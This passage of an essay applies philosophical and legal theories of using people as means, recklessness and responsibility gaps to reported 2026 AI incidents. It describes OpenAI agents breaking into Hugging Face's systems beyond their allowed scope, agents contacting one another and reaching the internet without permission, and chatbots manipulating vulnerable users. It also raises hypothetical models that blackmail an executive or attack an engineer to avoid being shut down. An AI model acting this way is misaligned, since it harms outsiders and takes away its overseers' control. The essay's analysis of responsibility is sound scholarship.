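Nobody is known to have been physically harmed in any of the real incidents. The agents on Tencent's platform apparently failed to get in, and Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems for about two days. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot. The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking only for information about a test and found nothing useful. Early on 12 July, something, probably an outside process, also stopped many of them at once, including the most important coordinators, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in June, when its on-call staff advised that an earlier test did not need to be stopped, but it did not detect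 the suspicious activity behind this attack until 19 July.

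## Using people merely as means, and who answers for harm nobody wanted

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, and the agents apparently had nothing against Hugging Face's staff. The staff still lost control of some of their systems. People harmed in this way may ask whether they were wronged any less because nobody meant them ill, and who should be held responsible for the harm.

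### What malice adds

In the arson example, the tenant dies whether the man hates her, wants to silence her as a witness or wants the insurance money. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much when he is trying to help you as when he wants to injure you or doesn't care whether you exist. But you will resent his indifference as well as his malice, because people expect others to take some account of them.

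English law doesn't treat a killing as less serious because the killer felt no hatred. Murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, whatever the motive. Judges often start from 15 years when they set an adult murderer's minimum term, but they normally start from 30 if he killed for gain, to obstruct justice or out of hostility to the victim's race or religion.

Malice does make a person more dangerous in one respect. A man who hates the tenant will try again if she escapes, but a man who wanted the insurance money has no reason to harm her once the insurer has paid.

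### Kant's formula and Parfit's gangster

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This principle does not forbid using people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, and usually neither does anything wrong.

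Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to this because he doesn't know the promise is false. The philosopher Onora O'Neill concludes that we use people merely as means when we leave them no chance to refuse, as when we deceive or coerce them. But someone who resuscitates an unconscious jogger also leaves him no chance to refuse, and doesn't seem to be using him merely as a means.

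Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, suggests that Kant was really asking whether people could rationally consent if they knew the facts. The jogger could, but most lenders could not. This test does not give everyone a veto. If rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life, you could rationally agree that they should save the stranger, and they may do it even if you object.

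Parfit argues that whether we treat someone merely as a means depends partly on what we would have done if the facts had been different. He imagines a scientist who experiments on animals in whatever way produces the best data, and who would cause them any amount of pain if it were slightly more convenient. She treats them merely as a means even when an experiment happens to be painless. A second scientist uses less effective methods to avoid hurting her animals. She uses them too, but her concern for them limits what she does.

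Parfit imagines a gangster who regards most other people as mere tools. When he buys coffee, he treats the seller as he would treat a vending machine, which he would smash if it were worth the trouble. But he pays for his coffee. Parfit concludes that the gangster has the wrong attitude to the seller but does not act wrongly.

You can also harm someone as a means without regarding her as a tool. Suppose you can save your life only by destroying a stranger's finger, and can avoid paralysis only by destroying a second one. If you destroy one finger and accept the paralysis, you may have acted wrongly, but you have given up a great deal for her sake. Parfit therefore thinks we should judge a harmful act by whether the harm is necessary for a good aim and proportionate to it.

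By Parfit's definition, a swindler does not treat a lender *merely* as a tool if he would never murder the lender's family and would not cheat the lender if it meant bankrupting him. This is awkward because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the swindler is still making the false promise that Kant condemned.

The gangster pays for his coffee because robbing the seller isn't worth the trouble, and the seller is safe only while that remains true. Similarly, the chatbots that learned to manipulate the vulnerable 2 per cent of simulated users behaved well towards the rest because good behaviour won those users' approval.

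### Using people and removing them

The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found a loophole, which *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) illustrates with a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government into surrendering. The pilot only needs the civilians to seem dead until the government surrenders, so strictly speaking he doesn't need them to actually die.

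Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, closes the loophole by asking whether an agent deliberately involved people in his plan, and whether that involvement harmed them. If both are true, he calls it direct agency, even if the harm achieves nothing. The dam company gains nothing from the lung disease of the labourers who dug its tunnels, but by Quinn's test the harm is direct, because the company brought them into the tunnels for its own purposes. The fishermen downstream suffer indirect harm.

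Quinn also separates two kinds of direct harm. An agent who does *opportunistic* harm benefits from the victim's presence, while one who does *eliminative* harm removes an obstacle that the victim presents. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan would have gone better or worse if the victim had never existed. The dam company needed labourers to build its tunnels and voters to win approval, so any direct harm to them is opportunistic. The family that refused to sell its farm made the project harder, so the company's direct harm to them is eliminative.

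In Quinn's view, direct harm is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. An agent who removes an obstacle presumes less, since he would have been happy for the victim to be somewhere else. Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants*, describes as standard the view that eliminative killing is easier to justify than opportunistic killing.

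But an obstacle can be innocent. Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, cites McMahan's example of a person who flees a maniac and finds a bystander blocking the only bridge. Pushing the bystander off would obviously be wrong. Jonathan Quong, who defends the distinction, replies that this would count as using him, because the bystander has a rightful claim to the space he occupies. By the same reasoning, the dam company uses the farm family, because it needs their land. Ross doubts that opportunistic killing is generally worse.

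An AI system that attacks an engineer to stop him switching it off also removes an obstacle. People often justify killing of this kind, called eliminative killing, by saying that the victim threatened someone's life. That would be a poor excuse here, because the engineer is entitled to switch the system off.

Quinn's test can also apply to harmless acts. McMahan points out that a jury summons deliberately involves a person in something that restricts her freedom. Quinn avoids condemning the summons by limiting his rule to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention behind them. McMahan replies with the example of a man who sends his rich uncle into a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him. Asking someone to close a window violates no right, but the man's hope changes the moral character of his act.

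Others doubt that an agent's attitude can explain why such acts are wrong. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can do permissible things for the very reasons Quinn finds offensive, much as the gangster does when he pays for his coffee.

### Seven ways to treat a person as a thing

In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists seven ways to treat a person as a thing:

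- using her as a tool (instrumentality)
- denying that she can decide for herself (denial of autonomy)
- treating her as unable to act (inertness)
- treating her as interchangeable with others (fungibility)
- treating her as something one may break (violability)
- treating her as something one may buy and sell (ownership)
- disregarding her experience and feelings (denial of subjectivity)

People do not treat every object in all of these ways. The owner of a Monet can sell it, but he would not break it or accept just any other painting in its place. Nussbaum also thinks that some of this treatment can be harmless between people. For example, a woman may use her lover's stomach as a pillow if he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow.

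Her list helps to separate different cases that the phrase "using people" covers. Jamaican planters owned the people they forced to work, and after 1807 these workers were harder to replace, which gave planters a reason to keep them alive. The Congo rubber companies did not own the villagers, but treated them as interchangeable and breakable. The replacement cost *R* in the wear-out example partly measures how interchangeable a worker is to whoever is using him.

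The list fits less well when a system has to get past people or influence them to reach its goal. A system that tries to avoid being switched off has to treat the engineer who could do it as someone who can act. A model that blackmails an executive relies on his fear, and a recommender tracks its users' reactions closely. These systems can predict people's feelings accurately while giving those feelings no weight. The philosopher Lina Papadaki has also objected that Nussbaum's account is too broad, since we treat each other in at least one of these ways all the time.

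### Can a system without attitudes use anyone?

Whether an AI system can treat people merely as means depends partly on what using someone involves. Lack of regard doesn't seem to be enough, since a vending machine has no regard for its customers, yet it would be odd to say it treats them merely as means. By one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent uses a person if it intentionally does something to her to achieve an end and intends her presence or participation to contribute to that end. If a system intends whatever serves as a means to its goal, then a model that threatens an executive to avoid being replaced is using him.

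Parfit's definition of "merely" is harder to apply because it depends partly on what the system would do in other circumstances. Researchers can test that by running the same model again with more to gain from hurting someone. If it harms people whenever doing so raises its score, it behaves like the gangster.

However, we condemn the gangster because he can understand that the coffee seller matters but doesn't care. A system that cannot understand this has no attitude to condemn, even though its effects are the same. Language models are difficult to classify because they can produce good explanations of why people matter, but nobody has established whether these explanations reflect anything like regard for people.

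People harmed by these systems can have a complaint whether or not the systems themselves can wrong anyone. On O'Neill's account, it matters whether a person had a chance to refuse, and someone deceived by a chatbot has no more chance to refuse than someone deceived by a salesman. If the chatbot cannot wrong the person it deceives, she can still complain about whoever trained it to win her approval by any means.

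### Intention, recklessness and negligence

How much we blame someone for a harm depends on what he knew as well as what he wanted. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, distinguishes four states of mind. Suppose a contractor demolishes an empty-looking building and kills a man who was sleeping inside:

| State of mind | The contractor |
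|---|---|
| Purpose | wanted to kill the man |
| Knowledge | was practically certain that the demolition would kill him |
| Recklessness | was aware of a substantial risk that someone was inside and disregarded it without justification |
| Negligence | should have been aware of that risk but was not |

If he searched the building properly and the man climbed in afterwards without anyone noticing, he may not be to blame at all.

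In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a search costs $1,000, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it would save somebody's life, and a court values the loss of that life at $10 million. *P* × *L* is $10,000, so the contractor should search. But if he cares only about money and has a one-in-20 chance of having to pay, he expects to lose $500 by not searching and saves $1,000. Liability gives a firm that ignores people's lives a reason to count them, but a weak one if few victims succeed in court.

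Facebook received repeated warnings before 2017 that hatred was spreading on its platform in Myanmar. If its managers understood the risk and did too little about it, they were reckless about the spread of hatred. Showing that they were also reckless about a massacre would require evidence that they were aware of that risk too. Similarly, an official who never thinks to ask whether a scheme like Robodebt is legal may be negligent. If he avoids asking because he suspects it is illegal, he is reckless.

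### Decisions that no director wanted

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. A company with a board and settled procedures can meet these conditions.

List and Pettit also show that an organisation's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is legal, safe and profitable:

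| | Legal? | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes launching the product, but if the board votes on the three questions separately and follows the results, the company launches it. If the product then injures people, the company has harmed them through a decision no director favoured.

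Critics reply that the directors chose this procedure and could see where it was leading. They also object that punishing a company mostly hurts shareholders and staff who had no say, while the people who made the decision may escape. List and Pettit accept that individuals can be responsible as well, and want the organisation to bear whatever blame would otherwise be left over. The critics' case is strongest where a few executives knew exactly what they were doing, and less convincing where each person made a reasonable contribution to a bad result, because punishing one of them would leave the procedure as it was.

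### Harm without a wrongdoer

Sometimes even the organisations have behaved acceptably. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She spends her savings on a car so she can live where rents are lower and still get to work. She finds a flat but can't afford the deposit of three months' rent, and she and her children face homelessness. Nobody she deals with breaks the law or treats her badly.

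Young calls this structural injustice. She argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce it shares a responsibility to change it, but she doesn't blame them for taking part. She thinks people have more responsibility if they have more power to change things or benefit more from how things are. Workers could end up in Sandy's position if many firms independently replace their staff with software, each for acceptable reasons.

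Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that Young's idea of responsibility concerns only the future. She argued that people who fail in a duty to act eventually deserve blame for it. This seems right. A developer who agrees that he should press for cheaper housing and then does nothing for ten years has done something wrong.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning while people use it may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. It would be unfair to blame them and pointless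 to blame the machine. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

The obvious objection is that somebody chose to use a machine knowing its behaviour was unpredictable. A zookeeper cannot predict what a tiger will do either, so he has to fence it in. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, similarly argue that AI need not create "ethics sinks", their term for arrangements in which responsibility disappears. They attribute these to how people design the technology and the institution. For example, an official may not understand how a system finds the disputed points in two documents, but she can read the documents and check its answer.

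Schmitz and Bryson also explain why holding an AI responsible would not work. People have lasting fears of losing their jobs or going to prison. A developer who gives a system an aversion to punishment can remove it just as easily. Naming a human supervisor is not enough either. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", in which an employee takes the blame for a system he could not really control.

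These replies greatly narrow Matthias's gap but do not quite close it. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still cause a kind of harm nobody had imagined. A court might then find no one at fault, but the law could still make the developer pay. In many countries, someone who keeps a dangerous animal has to compensate the people it injures, however careful the keeper was.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

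In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, when they could not complete their tasks. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to journalists calling the agents "rogue". He argues that the word implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, whereas OpenAI apparently had not forbidden the agents to hack. In his view, the word excuses the company from responsibility.

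An essay in Social Europe reaches a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and its test for agency is the ability to refuse a task. The essay argues that beings with real agency would have questioned impossible tasks or broken out to be free, whereas these systems broke out to finish their work. It concludes that responsibility lies with whoever set the goals and the conditions.

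Both arguments rely on the control condition of responsibility. OpenAI chose the tasks, the safeguards and the amount of monitoring, and on this view no other responsible agent shares the blame.

But Higgins's account does not fit the Hugging Face attack. Those agents had instructions to use only a specified flaw, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope, so his "easy solution" of disallowing hacking would not have been enough. The *Social Europe* argument also relies unnecessarily on a disputed view of agency. Blomberg argues that one agent can be blameworthy for another's action in much the same way as for the results of his own. Even if an AI agent had its own goals, the company that deployed it could be to blame for what it did.

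Calling an employee "rogue" does not have to excuse the organisation he works for. Kweku Adoboli, whom newspapers called a rogue trader, lost the bank UBS $2.3 billion through unauthorised deals. A court sent him to prison for fraud in 2012, and a British regulator fined UBS £29.7 million for the poor controls that had allowed the deals.

The opposing argument, like Matthias's, relies on the knowledge condition. On this view, people can't fairly blame a company for an act nobody could have foreseen. Higgins himself writes that the agents acted in ways OpenAI did not predict, and one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was also surprised by it.

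But the law of negligence does not usually require anyone to foresee the particular act. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a child could be expected to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion.

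OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that hundreds of its agents would attack Hugging Face to get past a check that did not exist. But in May its agents had already left one another messages and got onto the internet without permission, and in June its on-call staff had looked at signs of trouble and advised against stopping a test. This is reasonable evidence that the company was negligent. A charge of recklessness would need evidence that people at OpenAI knew the agents might attack outsiders and carried on without good reason.

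Since July 2026, it has been much harder for any developer to claim ignorance of this risk. A company that knows about the attack and runs similar agents without better safeguards will have been reckless if those agents break into someone else's systems, even if nobody could have predicted whose.
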